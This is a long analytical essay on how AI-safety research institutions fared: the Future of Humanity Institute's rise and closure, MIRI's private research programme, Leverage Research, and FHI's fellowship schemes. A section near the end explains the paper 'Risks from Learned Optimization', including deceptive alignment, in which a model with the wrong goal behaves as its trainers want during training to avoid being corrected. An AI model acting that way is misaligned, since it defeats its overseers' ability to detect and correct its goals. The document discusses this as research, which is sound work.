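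The governance work began because, even if researchers learned to build safe AI, somebody would still have to make companies and governments use it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled one reason they might not, which is that competitors in a winner-takes-all race are tempted to save time by neglecting safety. In 2017 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined the institute to lead a programme on AI governance, and a year later he published a research agenda for the new field. His group became the largest team at the institute. In 2021 it left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions, and it is now one of the leading organisations in its field, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

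The agenda passes the test of being used by others, since think tanks in several countries now work on AI governance. Ough thinks the field would have developed without the institute, but later and with fewer trained people. The institute's shelter seems to have mattered most at the start, when the subject had no obvious home in a university department, and four years later the team did better without it.

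Smaller ideas travelled too. The unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas described, concerns actions that any one group can take on behalf of everyone, such as publishing dangerous information. Suppose that five laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a publication to be safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

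A single laboratory would make the mistake one time in ten, but among five laboratories, at least one would make it about four times in ten, even if all of them meant well. The remedy is for each to give weight to the others' judgement, or for them to set up a body to decide for all of them. Institute researchers later advised other organisations on their policies for hazardous information.

Claims that rest on the later careers of alumni deserve more suspicion. Ough writes that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback "after a period at FHI", though he names only Leike in his magazine version. He doesn't explain in either version what their time in Oxford contributed. The institute has a better claim to a test of whether AI models give truthful answers, which Owain Evans developed with two of its research scholars and which major developers still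 use. Both the training method and the test are object-level research.

### The freeze and the closure

The institute had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising money, with occasional negotiated exceptions. By June 2022 its headcount had fallen to its 2017 level.

Sandberg describes bureaucracy slowly suffocating the institute. Staff once counted 308 emails that they had to read and write before they could spend one small grant, which the donor and the university had already approved. Jan Kulveit, who had led a successful project to forecast the spread of COVID-19, wanted to extend it to the whole world before the second wave. A donor offered the money, but the extension never happened because part of the money was for outside software engineers and the university would have found it too difficult to accept.

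The faculty had grievances as well. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and travelled without risk assessments. They also forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, so the faculty kept paying the monthly bill. These offences were trivial, but the two sides also disagreed about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the institute, told Ough that the philosophers valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". By then the institute had outgrown the faculty that housed it, and most of its employees weren't philosophers.

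The institute's growth may have been the main cause of its trouble. One commenter under *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down 2005 2024* had heard that the trouble came largely from expanding the governance team and the Research Scholars Programme, because the university disliked hiring so many junior people. The commenter calls this gossip, but it fits the dates. Another passage there compares Oxford to a coral reef and the institute to a fish that grew too big for its hole.

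Sandberg admits that the institute neglected university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the Research Scholars Programme, made a similar criticism more sharply when he resigned in August 2021. In his letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom told Ough that it set back the institute's administrative progress by about a year.

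In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him, investigated, and in August accepted that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. The affair can't have helped, but it came more than two years after the freeze. One contributor to the forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday*, who had been consulted for a review of the institute's position before the scandal, remembers relations as already "highly dysfunctional". Another sided with Oxford, arguing that some of the institute's later policy papers were closer to activism than to research. A third replied that social scientists publish policy recommendations all the time.

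In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to Bostrom, the university said that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part.

In a 2019 exercise, staff listed threats to the institute's existence, and many named administrative trouble. Ten voted for another worry, that too much of their research would end up in private documents that few people could use. They later considered handing management to a chief executive, moving to another department or leaving the university, but stayed because they valued the Oxford name. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

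Ough points out that the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional centre for big-picture research, survived in the same faculty. It has since closed too, as a discussion under *barkbellowroar's quick takes* mentions, so the comparison is no longer much evidence that being conventional helps an institute survive. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg writes that the Future of Humanity Institute closed before its time but that he is glad it didn't become "pointlessly self-perpetuating".

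### Shelter or rare people

The final report quotes a member who doubts that anyone could copy the institute from a template. The member attributes its success to rare people and a particular intellectual culture, and thinks that shielding those people from other demands helped only because they were already there.

There is good evidence for this. Bostrom had published on existential risk and invented the paperclip example before 2005, although he already had an Oxford research fellowship, which is a kind of shelter. The people whose contracts the institute didn't extend had the same freedom as those it kept. Money doesn't explain the results either, since Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* when the institute had little funding. Nothing the institute produced in its well-funded years had the same reach, although the freeze cut those years short. *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on threats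 to humanity, probably came closest, and a British prime minister quoted it at the United Nations.

The history of the AI chapter is the best evidence on the other side. If a funder had commissioned the book on threats to humanity, Bostrom would have had to finish that book first or break his contract. Drexler's long report and the early governance work also needed somebody to pay for them before their value was clear. This is consistent with the member's view, because he accepts that shelter can enable the right people. A donor needs to know whether those people would have done the same work in ordinary academic jobs. In these three cases, it seems unlikely that they would have done it as soon or at the same length.

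During the freeze, the senior researchers still had salaries and could choose their topics, but they lost younger colleagues and couldn't replace them. Some good work continued, including a widely noticed 2023 report on how to assess AI systems for consciousness. But the seminars tailed off, and Lewis Hammond, a researcher there, told Ough that the institute seemed to be "dying a slow death". This suggests that having colleagues around mattered as much to the institute as freedom from deliverables, though the pandemic and a move to another building also did damage at the time.

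Shelter can also protect bad work. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that a good part of the institute's research was poor and perhaps harmful. She thinks it was wrong to study AI, pandemics and climate change as separate risks when the same institutions and incentives produce many of them. The institute's defenders usually reply that a small group can't expect quick results from tackling such broad causes. Cremer also called Bostrom's leadership autocratic and said that he ignored signs of trouble. She said that stubbornness may suit a philosopher better than the head of an institute.

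Keeping distractions away from the researchers took a lot of work. Bostrom recalls that Singh worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time, and that a graduate of Yale Law School began as a volunteer doing basic office tasks. A similar institute should budget for enough administrators to do this work in normal hours.

Many of the institute's researchers have continued their work elsewhere. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center in Stockholm, which seems to offer him a similarly open brief. Moorhouse, another former researcher at the institute, moved to Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Forethought's *Fin Moorhouse* lists *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* among the articles Moorhouse has written since the move. Their output since 2024 shows that they could do without this particular institute, but it is little evidence of how they would have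 fared with no shelter at all, because both moved to other places that pay for big-picture research.

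## Closed research groups with little outside correction

A closed research group has funding for years, chooses its own topics and does work that outsiders can't see or test. Unlike a lone researcher, each member has colleagues who can find a slip in a proof or a badly designed experiment. But however much the members talk to each other, they rarely question assumptions they all share, and nobody outside knows enough about the work to do so.

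The Future of Humanity Institute published its main ideas, so outsiders could criticise them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, decided in 2018 to keep most of its research private. Leverage Research, based nearby, studied psychology and ways to improve the world from 2011 to 2019 and shared even less. It had social ties to these groups and ran some of the first effective altruism conferences, though it wasn't an AI safety organisation.

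### MIRI's open period

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to MIRI, he came to believe this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation shifted to working on how to make such AI safe. From 2013 it focused on agent foundations, the mathematics of what it means for a machine to reason and pursue goals well.

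Its best-known result is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Anyone who knows the definition of pi should then be certain of its trillionth digit, but people and machines need time to compute it. Logical induction is a theory of what probabilities to assign in the meantime.

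"Logical Induction" describes a market in mathematical statements. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents stands for a probability of 10%. Prices count as rational if no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that an algorithm can set such prices. If no quick method predicts which digits of pi are sevens, the price of "this digit is a seven" will approach 10 cents for digits too distant to compute, because traders could keep profiting from any other lasting price.

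The algorithm is far too slow to use. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, conceded in his *2018 update* that machine-learning researchers had no use for the theory and weren't meant to. He was excited because a few years earlier he and his colleagues couldn't have written down any theory of the subject. He called this kind of progress deconfusion, or becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

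In 2018, Garrabrant and Abram Demski published the embedded agency agenda, a list of open problems. Textbook theory treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside the game. But a robot is part of the world it acts on. It has no sharp boundary with its surroundings, is too small to hold a complete model of them, and has to reason about itself. Some of its parts may also work against the others. One of the agenda's four groups of problems is how such an agent can represent the large physical environment it belongs to. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) calls this group embedded world-models.

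Both pieces of work are old enough to count as lasting contributions, and a small field of researchers outside MIRI still works on these questions. The agenda is the more strategic of the two because it tells people which problems to take up. Protected time probably did a good deal to make it possible. Soares complained that AI had no venue where researchers could report that they had become slightly less confused about something, so an academic who needed publications would have had little reason to attempt this kind of work.

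### The decision to close

In 2017 MIRI began a programme alongside this work in which engineers would write software to test ideas for a more transparent alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small corrections. In November 2018 Soares announced that most of MIRI's results would stay inside the organisation unless its staff explicitly decided to release them.

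One reason for keeping research private was that publishing it might help others build dangerous AI. Soares compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic puts bounds on a computer's rounding errors, and publishing it doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory doesn't itself recognise cats in photographs, but it was central to discovering methods that do. He thought a successful theory of safe AI might resemble either one, and that nobody could tell which in advance.

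He also thought secrecy helped people think. Researchers who worried about where an idea might lead were shying away from it, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats. Secrecy would also save them the time they had spent explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders.

Soares compared those half-formed ideas to the laboratory notes of Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electricity and magnetism James Clerk Maxwell later turned into a few equations. Faraday is an odd model for private research, because he published his experiments for decades and could see from his coils and magnets when an idea was wrong. MIRI had much weaker tests. Soares wrote that for the moment people had to judge its progress mostly from abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations.

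He acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to recruit and raise money, and would get less feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere. It would try to offset the damage to recruitment, but he did not expect it to make up for any of the lost feedback. He still predicted a significant net speed-up, and said that none of his colleagues expected the research to die out soon.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He couldn't tell whether they had carried it out badly, whether the subject was too hard or whether the theory was flawed.

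The failure was expensive. MIRI (2025) reports that it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, with the peak in 2020, so it spent between $13.1 million and $15.4 million over 2019 and 2020 combined. Those figures cover all of MIRI's work, and it doesn't publish a full breakdown by project. In a discussion under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee called "the research push of 2020/2021" the right bet but said that it had produced "(essentially) nothing". Those dates are a little late for the programme Soares described, so the employee may have meant its last phase or a successor.

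MIRI's public research did better over the same years. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, including Garrabrant, published *Risks from Learned Optimization* in 2019. It examines whether training an AI system towards one goal could produce a system that pursues another, which researchers still call by the paper's name for it, the inner alignment problem. In 2020 Garrabrant published a new mathematical description of agents, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel published a mathematical description of reasoners that may be unable to imagine the true state of the world.

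This comparison doesn't show that openness made the difference, even though the two kinds of work shared an employer and a budget. Work that outsiders never saw could hardly have scored well on this test. MIRI also chose what to release, and warned in 2020 that its public work was unrepresentative.

### From research to public warnings

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and writing up its general views. MIRI (2024) concluded that safety research, its own and other people's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. MIRI had begun moving towards policy and public communication in 2023, after politicians and the public responded to warnings about AI better than it expected. Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, objected that research was still MIRI's main strength, and MIRI printed her objection in a footnote to the announcement.

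In 2018 Soares insisted that MIRI's research was not outreach of any kind. He and Yudkowsky have since written a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and MIRI campaigns for an international halt to developing the most advanced AI. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduces AI StopWatch, a news and commentary service that MIRI runs every day. Its governance team published six papers in the first half of 2026, and in October MIRI updated a memo on China's statements about AI governance. At the end of 2025 MIRI still supported a small amount of technical safety research.

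MIRI's finances are secure again. It tries to keep two years' spending in reserve, and large gifts in 2020 and 2021 allowed it to go without a fundraiser from 2019 until December 2025. The December fundraiser brought in $3.4 million of the $6 million MIRI hoped for. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Together these gifts roughly tripled its reserves, to about three years of projected spending.

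Fundraising is a crude form of outside review, and MIRI made no public appeals for six years. When it began asking small donors for money again, one of them requested a list of past projects with their costs, hours worked and any effects. A MIRI employee replied that the organization wanted the freedom to try strange things without justifying each one, and that donors who wanted something more definite would be right to give less. The employee also said that MIRI's private estimates of which projects would work had been fairly accurate, but outsiders cannot check this.

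### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders founded Leverage in 2011. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who joined as its spokesperson in 2019 after running the Centre for Effective Altruism, describes it as partly an experiment in how to organise early research. Leverage hired people with varied backgrounds and let them study whatever seemed worthwhile. Teams formed around shared interests, with little central management.

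Anders's theory of how beliefs fit together, which he called Connection Theory, guided much of the group's psychology research. Staff used it to develop methods of introspection, and a sister company, Paradigm Academy, taught some of them to the public. Other staff studied institutions and past civilisations. The group ended a line of research when it judged the work too hard or too dangerous, or when it had shown that something was possible.

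Leverage made little effort to explain any of this to outsiders. It published some material on Connection Theory and a long-term plan, but later took them down. Hesketh-Rowe says that answering questions in public had been slow and stressful, and that the experience made Leverage too sceptical of public discussion. She also says that readers took Connection Theory as a set of literal claims about the mind, when Leverage meant it as a framework worth investigating. A framework would be harder for critics to refute, because a false prediction need not count against it.

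An anonymous writer who befriended several members between 2016 and 2018 gave another account in *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, published in 2021. The writer says that perhaps half the members lived in a building Leverage ran. According to the same account, the organisation asked people to sign an agreement that barred them from publishing almost anything, though not everyone signed. Paid staff had sessions with a trainer who judged their work and acted as something like their therapist. The writer also says that members believed they had the only plan that could save the world, and that many ranked Anders among the best theorists alive. Members founded a cryptocurrency, partly to raise money for the group.

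The writer knew former members who felt severely harmed by their time there and others who thought it a deeply worthwhile experiment. This second-hand testimony is in tension with Hesketh-Rowe's description of autonomous teams, but the two could both be accurate, because people with no formal boss may still defer to a founder they admire.

Leverage broke up in 2019. Hesketh-Rowe wrote that this happened because the teams had grown apart and many staff who had come for open-ended research didn't want the central direction it now seemed to need. In *At LWCW I heard rumors that Leverage Research stopped existing*, one commenter believed that about four people remained at Leverage and seven at Paradigm, counting Anders in both. When asked whether the first eight years had been a good use of resources, Hesketh-Rowe wrote that she didn't know. She was optimistic about the psychology, but advised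 most outsiders not to change their minds on her word.

A commenter under *Zoe Curzi's experience with Leverage Research*, a discussion of a former member's critical account, was harsher, rating Leverage's output about 2 out of 10 and taking its change of subject as a tacit admission that the old methods hadn't worked. The reformed Leverage studies the history of science and, according to its *About Us* page, distributes its early psychology tools so that outsiders can test the ideas behind them. If it had done this in 2013, outside testing might have shown its staff which ideas were worth pursuing for another six years.

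### How a group loses correction

A research group can become isolated gradually. It stops showing its work to outsiders, perhaps for good reasons. Its members still check each other's work, but they joined because they share an outlook, so they tend to miss the same mistakes. With no outside test to settle a disagreement, they defer to whoever has the highest standing.

A made-up example shows why more colleagues don't solve the problem. Suppose that half of a group's serious mistakes lie in assumptions that no member questions, and that each member has an independent 30% chance of noticing any other mistake. Five members will together catch

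0.5 × (1 − 0.7^5) ≈ 42%

of all serious mistakes. A sixth member raises this to 44%. An outsider who has a 30% chance of noticing a mistake of either kind raises it to 59%.

Both groups lacked outside readers to some degree. MIRI withheld one large programme while its staff kept publishing other work, whereas Leverage withheld nearly everything. Jeff Kaufman argues in *Research Deprioritizing External Communication* (2022) that Leverage's researchers soon felt outsiders lacked the background to judge them, and then had no good way to tell whether their findings were new or valuable. He checked the essay with Leverage before publishing it.

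The evidence on shared assumptions is less clear. MIRI looked for recruits whose research taste was fairly close to that of its staff. When its own programme failed, its leaders remained just as pessimistic about everyone else's. Clara Collier, reviewing the 2025 book in *Asterisk*, argued that MIRI still tells the same story it told in 2008, although AI technology has changed completely. The MIRI employee replied that the danger never depended on the kind of technology. If that is right, MIRI was not wrong to keep telling the same story.

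Secrecy also can't have hidden the most obvious objection to the 2017 programme, that it sought an alternative to gradient descent just as gradient descent was succeeding. Soares guessed in 2018 that most outsiders would see no practical interest in the work, so he knew their opinion and discounted it. Publishing the code would have drawn detailed criticism but might not have changed his mind.

Hesketh-Rowe says that Leverage recruited people with different viewpoints. But if the anonymous account is right, they came to agree on the most important assumption, that no other group could succeed, and so had little reason to seek advice elsewhere.

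The last step fits Leverage better than MIRI. A trainer who is both manager and therapist has unusual power over a junior researcher, who may find it hard to say that the theory behind the sessions is wrong. MIRI's 2017 programme grew from the ideas of Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Yudkowsky and Soares effectively decided when it had failed. But they used their standing to end a project they had started, during the pandemic, when many of the researchers were living together in the countryside with even less outside company than before. MIRI credits that arrangement with faster feedback and more changes of direction, so a closed group can sometimes correct itself.

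### Other explanations

MIRI's programme probably failed mainly because the problem was so difficult. Nobody else has found the foundations it was looking for, including people who work openly. Outside readers could at best have ended the programme sooner, and perhaps not by much, since MIRI was already disappointed with its concrete results in December 2019 and gave up a year later. Difficulty explains less about Leverage because, although understanding the mind is hard too, other people could have tried out a method of introspection within months.

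Secrecy also had a safety purpose at MIRI. Soares said its early ideas were of little use to AI developers but might be dangerous to publish. Both claims can be true, because an idea that is useless now may help somebody ten years later. AI companies have since built their current systems with gradient descent, so they evidently didn't need an alternative from MIRI. This weakens the case for secrecy about the parts that failed, though publishing them could still have been harmful. Leverage also withheld some work because it seemed dangerous, though Hesketh-Rowe says the reason was often to save time.

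The best defence of MIRI is that stopping was a good result. It said publicly that its main project had failed, let some staff leave and eventually moved its money to other work. Many organisations would have renamed the project and continued it. Leverage never publicly announced a comparable conclusion about its psychology research.

Still, a good decision to stop is more useful to others if they can learn from it. The private programme is a case of drift because MIRI published three possible causes of the failure but no technical account of what it had tried, so another group could repeat the work without knowing it.

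MIRI had an option between publishing its research and keeping it entirely secret. In 2018 Soares wanted to be able to share findings with other closed safety groups, and a donor could make some outside sharing a condition of funding. Two outside reviewers, bound to secrecy and chosen partly because they disagreed with the group, could read the work once a year and advise the donor whether to keep funding it. They might leak or misunderstand something, but they would cost very little compared with a budget of $7 million a year.

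## Fellowships that pay people to explore

In 2018 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) started the Research Scholars Programme, which paid junior researchers for two years while they worked out what was worth working on. FHI's job advertisements drew plenty of applicants, but Sandberg recalls that staff often found them too attached to narrow topics and uninterested in linking their research to anyone else's. FHI created the programme to train the kind of researchers it couldn't find. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had a doctorate in pure mathematics and had moved on to moral uncertainty, ran it.

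He also made a wider complaint about academic careers in Times Higher Education's *Oxford career oasis gives scholars time to escape tunnel vision* (2021). Young researchers end up in fields that already have grants, supervisors and peers who respect the work. Few people take up important questions outside those fields, because they would wait longer for credit. Very few of FHI's academics had followed a straight path to their subjects, and he thought there should be a more deliberate way to get there.

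### How the programme worked

*Research Scholars Programme*, FHI's guide for applicants, describes the scheme as somewhere between a research degree, a residency and a research fellowship. Applicants sent a list of questions they were curious about, a list of projects that might be valuable, and short descriptions of two of those projects, including their biggest doubts about each. The ideas could be rough, and successful applicants could drop them on arrival. Applicants didn't need much research experience. FHI discouraged people who wanted close management. It also discouraged people who already knew what they wanted to work on, since they might do better in an ordinary doctorate.

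Scholars drew a salary on a two-year contract and kept most of their time for their own projects. Four times a year they could choose to do a six-week project with a supervisor. In the second year each scholar chose a larger project of three to six months, which had to aim at something tangibly useful. Scholars met a personal adviser every fortnight to discuss their plans, and every quarter they reviewed their progress with an advisory board they had picked. The programme also ran fortnightly seminars on unfinished work, weekly check-ins and occasional retreats, and it paid for research visits. The organisers expected people to need less of this structure over time.

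This arrangement came close to offering newcomers all four protections at once, which few others in the field have done. Its most unusual feature was a board that scholars chose themselves. The board gave them criticism from people who had no power over their next contract, though scholars may well choose lenient critics.

Hadshar (2020), in *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, reports that 9 people started from about 150 applications in the first round and 10 from about 250 in the second. Hadshar, who managed the programme, estimated from memory that just under half of the scholars had been unknown to everyone on the selection committee, which made selection fairly open for a small institute in a small field.

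The programme was also expensive. Open Philanthropy recommended £1,298,023 in May 2020 to hire future scholars, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*. The programme planned to take eight people in its next round. If the grant covered only those eight, for two years each, it came to about £81,000 per scholar per year, presumably including employment costs as well as salary.

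Whether two years is a sensible length depends on how much time there is. In an earlier talk on AI, Cotton-Barratt had distinguished timescales of about 5, 15, 40 and 100 years. Asked in *AMA*, an online question session, which of these the programme was for, Cotton-Barratt (2020) chose 40 years, with 15 years as a significant second target. Two years is a twentieth of 40 years but a fifth of ten, so anyone who takes the faster forecasts of 2026 seriously would struggle to defend the same design today.

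### What the scholars said

In August 2020 Hadshar published comments from about 11 of the first 19 scholars. She left out some of her questions, lightly edited the answers and warned that the sample probably wasn't representative. She was also advertising for a third cohort, so the complaints are more informative than the praise.

Participants liked the freedom. One called joining the programme the best career decision they could have made at the time, and another valued being able to work only on projects they believed in. Several wrote about personal growth, including time to look after their health. One found it "somewhat ironic" that the programme had done much more for their soft skills than for their career or their effect on the world.

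The same freedom caused most of the trouble. A scholar with a mathematics background had expected to cope, having written a master's thesis with barely any supervision. But in mathematics this person had years of practice, a group of peers, and a supervisor who had named the theorem to aim for, and a proof was either valid or not. At FHI, scholars could use any method from any discipline, and it was hard to tell whether a given paper was good or whether progress was too slow. Even an able person can start to drift in those conditions. A six-week project with a supervisor looks like a reasonable remedy, so it's a little odd that the project cycles were optional.

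Some scholars felt isolated even though the institute was crowded. One of the few philosophers wanted more senior people who could give guidance on philosophy. A scholar from another discipline sometimes felt the same way, and expected the feeling to be common among people who came to study a narrow topic in depth. The lunch conversations were evidently very good for ideas, but a colleague who can question your choice of topic may not be able to find a mistake in the details of your work.

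Another scholar had given fewer talks and attended fewer conferences than in two years at a previous employer, and concluded that people needed strong self-motivation to engage with the world outside FHI. For others, seminars, reading groups and colleagues' drafts filled the week, and one blamed these commitments for a less productive first year.

### How the programme meant to judge itself

Cotton-Barratt saw a risk that the scholars might all be doing fairly good things, yet achieve less on average than if they had never joined the programme. This could happen, he suggested, because ordinary academic pressure might be surprisingly good for motivation, or because the programme might be creating a community that was too inward-looking. A commenter under the Times Higher Education article made the first point more bluntly, writing that grit makes the pearl and recalling a famous scientist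 (evidently Einstein) whose day job was assessing inventions. The scholar with fewer talks and conferences is slight evidence that the community was too inward-looking.

Great success would mean a stream of major new projects, led by scholars who had used the time to think seriously about what was possible and who knew enough people to staff them.

To find out which was happening, the organisers recorded where scholars went next and planned to check again a few years later. They asked scholars how useful the programme had been and what they would otherwise have done. They looked at whether work done during the two years was directly useful, and formed their own impressions. They also compared the scholars with some people who had narrowly failed to join "for one reason or another", which is close to the comparison Thomas-Walters recommended in 2026.

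Cotton-Barratt had no plans to publish any of it, because it would be hard to protect the privacy of so few scholars. He liked the idea of releasing summary figures once there were more scholars. FHI doesn't appear to have done so, which is a pity, since hardly anyone else was collecting this kind of evidence.

Even so, the figures might not have shown much. The people who narrowly didn't join could include some of the few who had turned down an offer, and someone who declines a fellowship for a better job isn't a fair match for someone who accepts it. The groups were also tiny. If three of 19 scholars and one of ten near-joiners had gone on to do something major, the rates would have been 16% and 10%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in groups of that size.

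### What the scholars did next

Ten scholars left in the autumn of 2020, one more than the first intake, so at least one had presumably come from the second. FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* covers the eight who were willing to make their plans public:

- Cassidy Nelson continued as acting co-lead of FHI's biotechnology team while finishing a doctorate.
- Chris van Merwijk joined FHI's AI safety team.
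- Max Daniel became a manager of the programme itself.
- Carina Prunkl went to Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI as a postdoctoral fellow.
- Ashwin Acharya became an analyst at a think tank on emerging technology.
- Ozzie Gooen received $200,000 to run his own organisation, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute.
- Ondrej Bajgar had an offer of a doctoral place at Oxford, and Xavier Tierney began a master's degree in economics.

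Three of the eight stayed at FHI. This counts as a success, since the programme was partly a way to find future colleagues, but it is little evidence of how valuable two free years are to anyone else.

Prunkl is the clearest example of what the programme was for. She arrived with a doctorate in the philosophy of physics and left to work in AI ethics, and she told Times Higher Education that it is hard to change direction after a doctorate. Gooen's institute comes closest on the list to the new projects Cotton-Barratt hoped for, but Gooen had already been writing software and organising projects, so he might have founded it anyway.

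FHI was responsible for checking on alumni later, but it was in decline. The third cohort was due to start in April 2021, during the hiring freeze, and Cotton-Barratt resigned that August. Sandberg writes that the junior researchers FHI lost "have gone on to great things", and some former scholars now write strategy reports at Forethought. Cotton-Barratt wanted a follow-up that compared each career with what the person would probably have done otherwise, and neither piece of evidence can replace that comparison.

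Their writing is easier to trace. FHI lists fifteen pieces that scholars wrote or co-wrote up to 2021, and says the list is deliberately incomplete. The pieces range from a *Science* paper estimating how well restrictions slowed COVID-19 in 41 countries to a guide for AI researchers who had to write a statement on the wider impact of their papers. Scholars also advised the Czech and British governments on the pandemic and the Mexican government on its AI strategy.

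Most of the fifteen are object-level research. "Artificial Canaries", by Carla Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, comes closer to strategy because it is about early warning signs that could help societies govern AI before a problem arrives. So does Lukas Finnveden's attempt to extrapolate how well larger language models would perform. "Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction", which divides protection against catastrophe into prevention, response and resilience, is fully strategic research. But Cotton-Barratt and Sandberg, two of its three authors, already worked at FHI and didn't need a fellowship to write it.

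### Who can claim *Risks from Learned Optimization*

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which is on FHI's list, has clearly been of lasting use. It gave the field much of the vocabulary it still uses for AI systems that learn the wrong goal.

Training is a search in which an algorithm adjusts a model many times and keeps the changes that improve its score on some objective. "Risks from Learned Optimization" considers what happens if the trained model also searches, comparing possible plans and picking those that do well by a standard of its own. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimiser, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The model's standard may differ from the training objective, and making the two match is the inner alignment problem. Outer alignment is the separate problem of making the training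 objective match what the programmers want.

Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red:

training objective = 1 if the agent reaches a door, otherwise 0

learned objective = 1 if the agent reaches something red, otherwise 0

The two always give the same score in training, so no amount of watching the agent there would tell them apart. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent may go very competently to the wrong place.

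The most worrying version is deceptive alignment, in which a model has the wrong goal, represents the fact that it is in training, and behaves as its trainers want so that training doesn't change that goal. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger guessed that most existential risk from AI comes from failures of inner alignment, mainly deceptive alignment. He admitted that nobody yet had an example of it, but thought that waiting for one could be fatal because people would discover a good deceiver only after they had lost the power to correct it.

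The paper is technical, but it is also a strategic contribution because it changed which problems people thought they had to solve. Several institutions can claim some credit for it.

MIRI has the best claim to *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The paper's first page credits MIRI with supporting the research, and MIRI's *New paper* (2019) presents the work as its own news. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote the paper, was already on MIRI's staff. His co-author Evan Hubinger was a research fellow there by the time of the podcast, and had earlier interned at OpenAI under Paul Christiano, whom the paper also thanks.

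FHI's claim rests mainly on van Merwijk, who was a research scholar. The first cohort started in October 2018 and the paper came out in June 2019, so if he joined at the beginning, the programme had paid him for about eight months. The catalogue site Ecosyste.ms dates the online folder for the paper's source text to 12 February 2019, which suggests that at least some of the paper was written in that period. FHI can therefore fairly claim to have funded part of the time of one of the paper's five authors.

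FHI itself may have contributed more to the paper than its research scholars programme did. Sandberg's report includes a photograph of two other authors, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse, at an AI safety discussion at FHI in January 2018, nine months before the first research scholars arrived. Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, both of FHI, commented on drafts, according to the paper's acknowledgements. But the photograph shows only that Mikulik and Skalse attended one discussion, and it isn't clear where the five authors did most of their work.

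FHI and MIRI were both entitled to list the paper, but a donor deciding whether to fund two-year fellowships should give the programme little credit for it. The authors had other support, and van Merwijk could probably have taken part with a much shorter grant. Without this paper, the public case for the programme depends on career changes like Prunkl's and on publications whose later use nobody has measured.

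### Shorter programmes with mentors

The programmes that followed were much shorter, and most of them paired fellows with a mentor.

| Programme | Length | Who chose the question | Regular support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Scholars Programme, 2018 | Two years | The scholar | Adviser and self-chosen board |
| FHI summer fellowship, 2020 | Six weeks | Usually the fellow | Mentor, about weekly |
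| Philosophy fellowship, 2023 | Seven months | The fellow, within AI safety | Other philosophers and visiting speakers |
| PIBBSS fellowship, 2024 | Three months | Fellow and mentor together | Mentor and progress reports |
| Astra strategy stream, 2026 | Five months | Usually the mentor | Mentor and research manager, both weekly |

The change began at FHI in the summer of 2020, when Hadshar and Eliana Lorch ran a six-week remote fellowship for 27 people, chosen from about 300 applicants. It grew out of an earlier fellowship that research scholars had helped to run at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Nearly half of the fellows worked on AI governance, and five on macrostrategy. All but three had a formal mentor, whom they met roughly once a week.

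Hadshar and Lorch published far more about these six weeks than FHI did about the two-year programme. Fellows rated the summer 8.6 out of 10 compared with what they would otherwise have done. They rated mentoring highest, followed closely by introductions to FHI staff. The median fellow began with five contacts they could ask for advice who knew more than they did about the long-term future, and ended with eleven. Two people decided against research careers, which is better to learn in six weeks than in two years.

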